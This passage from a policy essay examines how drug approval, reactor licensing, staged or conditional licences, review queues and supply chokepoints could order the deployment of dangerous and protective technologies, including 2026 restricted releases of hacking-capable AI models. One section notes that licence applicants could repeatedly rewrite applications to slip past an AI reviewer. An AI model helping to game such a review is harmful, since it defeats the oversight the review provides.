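| Designing the trial and opening clinics | 9 months | 1 month |
| Recruiting patients | 18 months | 9 months |
| Following the last patient | 24 months | 24 months |
| Analysing results and writing the application | 9 months | 1 month |
| Official review | 12 months | 2 months |
| Total | 72 months | 37 months |

AI halves the total time in this example, so the two years of follow-up go from a third of it to about two thirds. The estimate for recruitment is the least certain. AI could search medical records for suitable patients, but they would still have to agree to take part, and there may not be enough of them if the disease is rare.

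Researchers could also replace the two-year outcome with an early sign that predicts it. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts, and national death statistics later confirmed the benefit. AI might find many more such signs, but researchers would still have to check that each one predicts the later outcome. That usually takes data from longer trials, which may not exist for a new type of drug.

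### AI-designed drugs in trials

The most visible gains so far are in finding molecules. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. The company says it took about 18 months to go from target to candidate drug, compared with 4.5 years in the table from Paul and colleagues. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. The evidence is promising but weak, because only 18 of the 71 patients took that dose. By the time the results were published, more than four years had passed since Insilico chose the molecule, and the drug had not yet started phase 3.

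AI may also help more drugs pass clinical trials. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, the figure was about 40 per cent, close to the historical average and based on only ten molecules. If these rates held and success rates in later phases stayed the same, about 22 per cent of drugs entering trials would reach the market, compared with 12 per cent now. A planner who needed one working drug could then test fewer candidates side by side, but each would take as long to test as before.

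Longer trials can also overturn good early results. In 2025 Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, abandoned a treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain because longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists found with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, had better prospects for approval after succeeding in phase 3 in late 2025.

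### Changes at the FDA in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA announced a new kind of voucher for drugs that serve national priorities. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* aims to review these drugs in one to two months without changing the standards for safety and effectiveness. Companies can submit parts of an application early, and senior officials discuss the application with the reviewers.

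Aaron Kesselheim, a physician at Harvard Medical School, doubts that the agency can do this without cutting corners. In *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions*, he told The Scientist that reviewers usually reanalyse a company's data from scratch so that the company's presentation doesn't sway them. Strong AI could do that work well, so his objection applies more to today's agency than to a future one. Even so, cutting a review from twelve months to two would shorten the nine-year gap by less than a tenth.

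The vouchers are a rare case of a regulator deliberately putting some products ahead of others. The priorities include not only responding to health crises but also lowering prices and moving production to the United States, and one voucher sped up the review of a higher dose of the weight-loss drug semaglutide. In a June 2026 letter on the website of the consumer group CSPI (2026), opponents argued that such priorities fall outside the FDA's remit and politicise the choice of drugs. Anyone who wanted to use vouchers to speed up protective technologies would face the same pressure to add other goals.

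The FDA's commissioner voucher programme may already be over. In November 2026 Reuters reported, citing six anonymous sources, that the agency had shelved it. By then 22 drugs had received vouchers and 12 had won approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. The agency told BioSpace that work was continuing, but it had issued no new vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May.

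Makary and his deputy Vinay Prasad also announced that the FDA would normally accept one main trial, instead of the traditional two, if it came with supporting evidence such as laboratory work showing how the drug acts (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). They put the cost of a single trial at $30 million to $150 million. The FDA could still ask for a second trial if, for example, the drug's mechanism was unclear or the first trial had measured only an early sign of benefit.

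Two trials are a strong filter because a useless drug would have to pass both by chance. Prasad and Makary calculate that a useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. But they argue that modern drugs rarely reach a final trial without good biological reasons to expect them to work.

This matters more when a smaller share of the drugs entering final trials work. Suppose each trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time. If half of the drugs work, about 3 per cent of those that pass a single trial will be useless. If only one in twenty works, the figure is about 35 per cent after one trial and 1.4 per cent after two. The high historical pass rate in phase 3 suggests that the share of today's drugs that work is closer to half than to one in twenty. AI could raise that share by choosing better molecules, or lower it by making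 weak candidates very cheap to produce.

The new one-trial default will probably save less time than it seems to. A 1997 law had already let many recent drugs reach the market on one main trial, as BioPharma Dive points out, and companies often run two trials side by side. The policy is also unfinished. Mondaq's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance On Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft that explains when one trial is enough. A critic quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* thought the policy conflicted with the agency's recent rejections of drugs for lack of evidence.

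Other changes affect the steps before the main trials. The FDA said in April 2025 that it would move away from animal testing, and BioSpace's *FDA Policy Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that draft guidance in March 2026 let companies propose tests on cells or in computer models instead. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes Operation TrialBlazer, a government plan to start human trials sooner, partly out of concern that companies are moving early trials to countries such as China. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) reports that the FDA proposed in February 2026 to accept a "plausible mechanism" as part of the case for treatments designed for one or a few patients, where a randomised trial is impossible. If regulators extended that approach to common diseases, AI could affect approval times much more, because it can produce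 explanations of how a drug works far faster than anyone can run trials.

The FDA's limited capacity, however, can slow its reviews. The agency gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, but a year later leadership changes had made the future of its AI strategy uncertain (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). In November 2026 it had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs after losing many staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). A shortage of reviewers can delay both protective and dangerous products, so it lengthens the gaps between them without improving their order.

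### The costs of delay and of unsafe drugs

In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs each year had fallen by more than half since the law passed. He thought patients had lost more by missing good drugs than they had gained by avoiding useless ones. But the number also fell in other countries, so the law probably did not cause the whole decline.

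Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines. Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most about 56,000. The same year, Carpenter and colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later than drugs approved at other times. FDA economists disputed the data behind this finding. If it is right, adding reviewers is a safer way to speed up reviews than setting deadlines for existing staff.

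Drugs that are later withdrawn can harm many people before anyone notices. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, and Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that it caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Downing and colleagues (2017) found that 71 of 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 were later withdrawn or received a serious new warning or a safety notice. The first such event typically came about four years after approval.

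Trials miss these problems partly because they enroll too few patients. If nobody among 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a drug taken by ten million people would harm 10,000 of them. Approval is therefore a poor test for rare disasters, even when the company and the regulator both do their jobs well.

All these studies concern ordinary medicines, for which delay leads to deaths and a bad drug harms only the people who take it. They are a strong reason not to slow every medicine in the hope of catching a dangerous one. They are little help in judging how much delay would be worthwhile for a technology that could kill people who never chose to use it.

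### Licensing a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. Under Part 50, its oldest set of licensing rules, a company needs a construction permit to build a plant and a separate operating licence to run it. The NRC can stop a finished plant from opening, which is expensive for the owner. Under Part 52, the NRC can instead issue a combined licence, with most questions settled before construction. It can also approve a standard design or a site in advance.

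Past reactor reviews took years. Georgia Power's parent company applied for a combined licence for two new reactors at Plant Vogtle in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016, and the NRC completed the certification in January 2023. NuScale had spent about $500 million on developing the design and preparing the application. Its first American project was cancelled in November 2023 because of rising costs, so the approved design was not built.

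The NRC also charges applicants by the hour for its reviews. In his May 2025 order on the agency, President Trump suggested that the NRC designed its fees and long reviews to "maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development," according to Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). Congress had already told the agency, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, to cut fees for advanced reactors and simplify approvals at existing power plant sites. From October 2025 the NRC charged developers of advanced reactors $148 an hour, less than half its normal rate of $318.

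The 2025 order gave the NRC 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide whether existing ones could keep running. It also called for the agency to weigh economic and national security benefits alongside safety. Applicants still have the burden of proof under a deadline, since the agency can refuse an application at the end of 18 months. But a deadline weakens the brake if officials under pressure would rather approve a doubtful application than refuse it.

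A newer set of rules, Part 53, took effect in April 2026 as an alternative to the existing ones. The older rules were written mainly for reactors cooled by ordinary water, and developers of other kinds often had to ask for exemptions. Part 53 lets them use risk analysis to show that a design is safe, and NRC officials say developers can complete licensing in stages. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reports that officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by perhaps half. These are forecasts by the agency that wrote the rules, and nobody has yet built a reactor under Part 53.

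Opponents of a reactor also have less time to fight it now. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes new rules published in November that fit contested hearings into the 18-month and 12-month schedules. Meanwhile, the agency has been losing experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that interns and fellows would replace the most senior people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The White House's 2027 budget proposes cutting nearly 200 more jobs.

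### Licensing time and construction time

The reforms have more clearly sped up permitting than construction. TerraPower, which is developing a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, applied for a permit for its plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in March 2024 and received it two years later. The NRC completed its technical review in less than 18 months, nine months faster than it had expected. TerraPower does not expect to finish construction until February 2031, according to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*, and the plant still needs an operating licence.

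Official review times also leave out the work that companies do with the regulator before they apply. Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project* reports that the NRC met its 18-month schedule for reviewing four reactors at a chemical site in Texas and issued the permit on 9 November 2026. The companies had worked with the agency since 2018, so the formal review took less than a fifth of that time. AI could probably shorten much of the earlier work, which involves a lot of analysis and documents, but it could not replace physical tests of new fuels and materials.

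The holder of a permit does not have to build. Dow, the chemical company that would own the Texas plant, will not consider a preliminary investment decision until 2027. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, received a permit for a small reactor in 2026 without announcing when construction would start, according to T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor*.

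At Vogtle, the new reactors began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024. Licensing took about four of the fifteen to sixteen years the whole process lasted, so an instant licence could have saved only about a quarter of the time. Regulation can also slow construction, because inspectors can reject work and some design changes need approval. Fuel can cause delays too. In 2022 TerraPower postponed its Kemmerer reactor by at least two years because the only commercial supplier of the fuel it needed was in Russia.

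For now, construction holds back reactors more than licensing does. An industrial explosion could reverse that. If robots cut construction at a plant like Kemmerer from five years to six months, an 18-month review would take up three quarters of the two-year total. Licensing would become a more important brake, and the plant's owners would have much more to gain from weakening it.

### What the rules leave out

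The FDA controls what companies sell as medicine, but it does not license most laboratory research. Scientists can design a dangerous molecule and publish the design without the agency's permission. Once the FDA approves a drug for one disease, doctors may generally prescribe it for others. Radley and colleagues (2006) found that this off-label use made up about a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs. Approving a drug for a harmless use can therefore allow doctors to prescribe it for a risky one. Patients can also travel to clinics in countries with looser rules.

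The NRC has more control over possession, because companies need a licence to hold reactor fuel. But it does not license reactor design software and has no authority over the reactors that power warships. Another of Trump's May 2025 orders made it possible for the Energy and Defense Departments to approve reactors on federal land without a direct role for the NRC, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. In August 2026 the Army awarded five companies up to $2.2 billion to build and run very small reactors at military bases.

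Military projects can speed up civilian ones. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that developers may now use test results from the two departments' reactor programmes in commercial applications, as long as they identify any differences between the tested reactor and the commercial one. Critics of the rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, worried that some of the data might be secret and that the military accepts different risks. The NRC replied that it would still conduct an independent review. A planner should treat a military exemption as a possible head start for civilian deployment, especially when the military version produces the evidence that a civilian regulator wants.

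Both regulators also ask a narrow question. In 2010 the American Physical Society, a professional body for physicists, petitioned the NRC to assess, before licensing any new enrichment plant, whether it would help nuclear weapons spread. A company was then seeking a licence to enrich uranium with lasers, which some physicists feared would be easier to hide than existing methods. The NRC licensed the plant in 2012 and rejected the petition in 2013, saying that its existing rules on security and secrecy were enough. The company never built the plant. But the case is the closest that either regime has come to the problem of easy nukes, and the NRC examined the safety and security of one plant without separately assessing what might happen once the world knew that the method worked.

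### Who the brakes slow down

Approval rules can make the order of deployment worse because they delay only people who obey the law, including most makers of protective technologies. Suppose approval adds three years between a technology's invention and its deployment. If a dangerous technology and its protection both need approval, the protection's lead stays the same. If a terrorist deploys the dangerous technology without applying, only the protection is delayed, and its lead falls by three years.

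Vaccines are an example of this problem. BioSpace reports that in January 2026 Moderna stopped all late-stage development of its mRNA vaccines for infectious diseases because it expected too little return under American vaccine policy. That policy can leave fewer companies ready to respond to an engineered virus, and it cannot stop someone from releasing one. Governments can relax the rules in an emergency, as they did for Covid vaccines, but this helps only if a company has a vaccine to offer.

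Some dangers depend on firms that obey the law. Pharmacies, insurers, lenders and grid operators will rarely deal with an unlicensed drug maker or reactor company, and a court can seize the assets of a company that tries to operate without a licence. Approval can therefore be a powerful brake on a product that becomes dangerous through mass use, such as a drug that slowly makes people dependent. Licensing would also delay a reactor design that could spread weapons material if utilities in many countries bought it. But approval and licensing offer almost no protection when a single user is enough to cause the harm.

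Even for mass-market products, the brake holds only as long as governments want it to. American officials have mostly been loosening these rules since 2025, and the effort has continued without the people who started it. BioSpace's *FDA's latest rare disease framework seeks to prioritize consistency in flexibility* describes a further attempt, in October 2026, to speed up treatments after Makary and Prasad had left. Individual programmes are less stable, as the vouchers show. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term. A planner setting a ten-year order cannot assume that today's approval times will last five years.

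The law also gives these regulators no general power to decide which technology is deployed first. The FDA has to judge each drug on its own, so if a company proves that its drug is safe and effective for patients, the agency can't refuse approval on the grounds that a defence against some wider misuse of the same technology isn't ready. To make one technology wait for another, legislators would have to write that condition into the licence.

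## Writing licences that put one technology before another

A licence that puts one technology before another has to depend on something outside the product, such as how many people a vaccine already protects. Legislators could write this into the licence as a condition, a series of stages or a cap on volume. They could also tell officials which applications to read first.

### Conditions, stages, caps and priorities

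A conditional licence forbids anyone to deploy the dangerous technology until the protective one reaches a stated level of coverage. For example, a government could refuse to license software that designs viruses for gene therapy until the suppliers that fill 98 per cent of DNA orders screen those orders. The company applying for the licence then has a reason to pay for the screening, because each month of delay costs it sales.

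The coverage figure should come from a body that the applicant does not control, since the applicant gains from a high number and its rivals may gain from a low one. It should also measure protection in use. Inspectors could place fake orders for dangerous products and count how many suppliers fill them, which is a better test than asking suppliers whether they own screening software. The main risk is that coverage levels off below the threshold, as adoption of hybrid corn did in western Nebraska. A temporary delay then becomes a permanent ban, and pressure grows to lower the threshold. Legislators could set a date on which they must vote again if coverage has stalled.

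A staged licence starts with a few vetted users and admits more as the regulator sees how safely they use the technology. The regulator has to count accidents, leaks and attempted misuse at each stage, but small stages provide weak evidence. If 50 users go a year without an incident, the true rate could still be about 6 per cent per user per year. Vetted users are also the people least likely to cause harm, so their clean record is a poor guide to what the next group will do. Before each step, the regulator should pay experts to try to defeat the safeguards. It should also check that it could reverse the step, because nobody can recall a stolen design.

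A cap limits how much of the dangerous technology people may make or use. It suits harms that build up with use, such as damage to the ozone layer, and is easiest to enforce where a few factories make the whole supply. The cap can rise as protective technology is deployed, for instance by allowing a city a hundred more delivery drones for each new drone detector. Caps fail when a single unit can cause a catastrophe or when people can produce the technology secretly. Permit holders may also lobby for a higher cap once they have invested in using the technology.

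Under a priority rule, officials read applications for protective technologies first, which makes a difference only if there is a queue. Officials have to identify these applications before studying them, and every applicant has a reason to call its product protective. Politicians can also add their own favourites, as they did with the FDA's vouchers.

### How a queue creates an order

Suppose an agency decides 50 applications a year and receives 50. AI then makes applications so easy to prepare that filings rise to 500. The backlog grows by 450 a year, and a new applicant's wait is

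Wait = backlog ÷ decisions per year

After one year, the wait is 450 ÷ 50, or nine years. After two years it is eighteen.

| Time of filing, after the surge begins | Backlog | Wait | Time of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | about 38 | 9 months | 10 months |
| 6 months | 225 | 4.5 years | 5 years |
| 1 year | 450 | 9 years | 10 years |

If the agency takes applications in the order they arrive, decisions come ten times as far apart as the filings did. If the dangerous technology's developer files one month after the surge begins and the protective technology's developer files after six, they get approval after ten months and sixty months, more than four years apart. Nobody chose this order, which favours whoever can file soonest, and the maker of a vaccine may have to finish years of trials before filing.

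Priorities can fix this, but only if few applicants qualify. If 40 of the 500 filings are for protective technologies, the agency can decide all of them within the year and has 10 decisions left for the other 460. After a year, a new applicant without priority faces a wait of 45 years. That would greatly delay dangerous technologies, but also every harmless one in the same queue. If 200 applicants persuade the agency to give them priority, the priority queue grows by 150 a year, and after one year its wait is three years.

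The law also has to say what happens when the agency doesn't decide in time. If silence means refusal, a backlog slows deployment. If an applicant may go ahead unless the agency objects by a deadline, as with the FDA's 30-day limit for starting human trials, an overloaded agency could let hundreds of products through without reviewing them.

People who maintain open-source software, often as volunteers, already face a similar surge in security reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that the security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine messages a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called his project's security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because many researchers were using the same AI tools to find the same flaws. Licensing agencies could expect duplicates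 too, and a substantial fee for each application would discourage companies from filing hundreds of slight variants.

### Review by AI

An agency could also use AI to read the applications. Suppose 5 of the 500 applications each year involve a serious danger that is hard to spot, and an AI reviewer flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 29 a year, few enough for officials to study carefully, and would miss a dangerous one about every two years. If the error rates are right, using the reviewer is much better than having a nine-year queue.

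Evidence from software suggests that an AI model's ratings of risk may not be reliable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that experts checked 1,752 flaws that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had rated as serious. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model's rating implied. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

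Those were honest mistakes, but some licence applicants would try to mislead the reviewer. An applicant with access to the same model could rewrite an application until it passed. A blind spot in the model could also affect every application, whereas human reviewers tend to miss different things. The agency could reduce these risks by keeping its model private, using several unrelated models, and sending a random sample of cleared applications to human reviewers. It should also write its licence conditions before it speeds up review, because the backlog may have been unintentionally delaying dangerous technologies.

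### The economics of waiting

How long a licence should hold back a technology depends on how people learn about its harms. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a case for gradual adoption. In their model, each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster, after which some industries will be unable to switch back. For society as a whole, it is worth letting an industry adopt once

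Extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if unable to switch back

Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In Acemoglu and Lensman's worked example, people start by seeing a 20 per cent chance that the technology will prove disastrous, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to appear. Ten years without a disaster would lower that chance to about 13 per cent, and twenty years to about 8 per cent. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

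Assuming that damage grows with capability, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because it becomes dangerous faster. More of its benefits also lie in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead favours faster adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harms show up only in real use, so people learn nothing about them by waiting.

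A made-up example shows how much learning from use matters in Gans's model. Suppose there are two equally important periods, and full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also does damage of 4 in each if the technology is harmful. Without any learning, a planner should allow the technology only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25 per cent. If full use in the first period reveals the harm and the planner can then withdraw the technology, it is worth trying as long as that chance is below 40 per cent.

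If the planner cannot withdraw a technology, partial use is often the best choice. Gans assumes that the chance of noticing harm equals the share of possible users who adopt. If the chance of harm is 20 per cent, the planner should let about two thirds of them adopt at first, whereas everyone should adopt if early use would teach the planner nothing about harm. If the chance is 26 per cent, about half should adopt, whereas nobody should without that learning. Learning by doing therefore makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a mildly pessimistic one bolder, which is a good argument for staged licences.

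Gans's argument fails for a technology whose first misuse would be a catastrophe, because planners would learn of the danger too late. A planner should use it for harms that early users would reveal while the harms were still small. For an engineered virus, the planner has to rely on laboratory evidence and wait for the protection.

In a second paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans asks whether regulators should act before a technology is in use or afterwards. He compares a ban on using a harmful technology, a ban on research into it, a tax, and liability, which makes users pay for harm once it happens. A research ban does worse than a ban on use, because people can keep using the harmful version that already exists. Liability does best in most of his cases. It makes firms take account of harms that are still uncertain, while letting them use a technology whose benefits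 exceed its harm.

Gans again assumes that people learn about harm only through use. Liability also works only if whoever caused the harm can pay for it. A company that caused a pandemic could not compensate the victims, and the threat of a lawsuit would not deter a terrorist. The order of deployment matters most in these cases, so the licence has to come before use.

Acemoglu and Lensman also show that taxing every industry at the same rate can slow adoption but can't change which industry adopts first, because firms respond to their own losses and not to the public's. A social media company, for example, might profit from disinformation that damages democracy, and so adopt early. They find that a policy they call a regulatory sandbox can change the order by letting industries with little potential for damage adopt freely and making the others wait until a set date.

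A sandbox works much like a conditional licence, but it depends on a date instead of a coverage figure. A date is easier to enforce, but it arrives whether or not the protection is ready. Acemoglu and Lensman's model does not include a protective technology, although they note that faster adoption can become the best choice if something prevents misuse. This possibility is the economic case for making the licence depend on coverage.

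### Collingridge's dilemma

All these designs need a regulator who can still act after learning of a harm. This is difficult because a technology is easiest to control when people know least about it. This problem is called Collingridge's dilemma, although *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* disputes that it is a true dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the early ignorance partly to the fact that a young technology is still changing. Its effects become clear only once people have scaled it up and built it into their economic and social lives.

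Collingridge advised people to make decisions they could easily reverse rather than rely on better prediction. A licence is easier to reverse if it expires after a few years unless the holder shows again that the product is safe. Without an expiry date, the regulator has to prove that the product is harmful, against a company that by then has customers, employees and lobbyists. The regulator can also require users to keep the older technology in working order. Both measures make it more likely that people can switch back, so in Acemoglu and Lensman's formula they allow earlier as well as safer adoption.

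### Restricted release of AI models in 2026

In 2026 AI companies ran something close to staged licences, but set the terms themselves. In April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. It expected other developers' models to have similar hacking abilities before long, and wanted defenders to repair critical software first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic thought many rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months.

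The following week Anthropic released two models with different safeguards. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that everyone could use Fable 5 but only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. The public had therefore waited about two months. Anthropic had made the wider release depend on stronger safeguards against misuse, not on how many flaws defenders had fixed, so this was a staged licence without a coverage condition.

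The US government then imposed its own condition, ordering Anthropic on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on the company's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. It presumably had no reliable way to check nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they now need one. McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) reports that access returned after 19 days, with new safeguards. The episode shows how quickly a company can withdraw a product that runs on its own computers, and how a condition that nobody can check can become a complete ban.

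OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers approved defenders two tiers of access after checking their identity and intended use. The Blue tier provides general models, and the Red tier provides models trained for hacking. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports OpenAI's own figures for a set of high-risk requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary users and 2 per cent for Blue users, so the Blue tier barely widened access for these tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95 per cent.

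In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models whose hacking abilities it classed as "critical", to vetted Daybreak participants first. Paying customers complained, and within hours OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "messy rollout" and promised broader access soon, as TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports. A regulator would have been under less commercial pressure to widen the release. Even so, OpenAI was still restricting its strongest hacking tools two months later, when it opened a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Red customers.

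Only some defenders used the time. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Anthropic's public Opus 4.7 model to check their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Red Hat, a software company with 20,000 engineers assigned to the work, fixed over 400 new flaws in shared Java code between June and October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026). OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found and helped to patch hundreds of flaws in Linux. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) puts the cost at $1.2 million. It also reports that researchers complain the limits on Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open models.

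Open-source maintainers did much less with the head start. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had patched 75. Some asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found the low number suspicious and objected that outsiders could not check the data. By November, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 fixes among the roughly 5,100 distinct flaws that Anthropic had listed and reported, or about 4 per cent. Only 15 of those fixes had appeared since September.

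The 4 per cent figure is probably too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and the register leaves out much of what Glasswing partners repaired in their own software. But even several times that share would be far from enough. Restriction gave people time, and those with paid engineers and control of their own code used it. A planner who wants such a delay to protect everyone should fund repairs from the first day and count the patches users have installed, not the flaws a model has found.

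If Anthropic's licence had barred a general release until maintainers had fixed 90 per cent of the reported flaws, Anthropic would still have been waiting in November, by Garrity's count. GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview on one hacking test, and by then it had been publicly available to download for about three months.

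## Controlling materials and equipment

Licensing does little to stop people who never apply for a licence, but they usually need something that governments may be able to control, such as enriched uranium or a length of DNA. A chokepoint is a material, machine or supplier that a technology needs and that few parties control. Controlling a chokepoint can delay determined buyers, sometimes for years, but it seldom stops them permanently.

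### What makes a good chokepoint

An input is a good chokepoint if it meets five conditions. The dangerous technology requires it, and users can't easily replace it. Few companies or countries make it. Inspectors can detect it or notice when some goes missing. Sellers can tell harmful purchases from innocent ones, so they can refuse the harmful ones without stopping ordinary trade.

Laboratory pipettes are necessary for most work with pathogens but meet almost none of the other conditions. Many companies make them, school laboratories use them, and a seller learns nothing about a buyer's plans from an order. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, describes a comparison of more than 200 possible points of control in biology, from pipettes to safety cabinets, in which none was as promising as synthetic DNA.

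The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Condition | Nuclear material and enrichment equipment | Made-to-order DNA | Chemical precursors | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Strong: every bomb needs the material | Strong: almost all pathogen engineering uses it | Medium: many possible weapons and routes | Strong for training the largest models |
| Hard to replace | Strong for material, weak for equipment | Medium: laboratory machines can make some | Weak | Medium: more efficient software needs fewer |
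| Made by few | Medium | Medium: about 200 makers of long sequences | Weak | Strong |
| Easy to detect | Medium: material is measurable, but small plants are easy to hide | Strong: the order contains the sequence | Weak | Medium: data centres are visible, but chips are easy to smuggle |
| Separable from innocent use | Medium | Strong | Weak | Weak |

Strength on four conditions may not make up for a bad failure on the fifth. For example, only a handful of companies can make the best AI chips, but a customs officer can't tell whether a chip will be used to design weapons or recommend films.

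### Nuclear safeguards and supplier controls

Countries that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check these declarations against their own measurements, seal containers and put cameras in storage areas. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. If that much unirradiated material went missing, the agency would aim to detect the loss within about a month.

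These safeguards are meant to give other countries enough warning to react if a government takes its own material, which they can't physically prevent. They used to cover little beyond the sites a country had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme, and in 1997 the IAEA introduced an extra agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

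Supplier controls apply earlier, when goods are sold. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to sell reactors, enrichment equipment and similar goods only under safeguards. Since 1992 they have also controlled goods with other industrial uses, such as precision machine tools. The United States sets further conditions, which *Nuclear Trade Controls*, by the think tank CSIS, compares with other suppliers' guidelines. CSIS sees merit both in denying countries equipment and in discouraging them from wanting weapons.

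Studies disagree about how much denying equipment has achieved. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* used data on sensitive nuclear transfers and found that countries that received such help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. This suggests that refusing to help makes a difference, although the countries that most want a bomb probably also look hardest for help.

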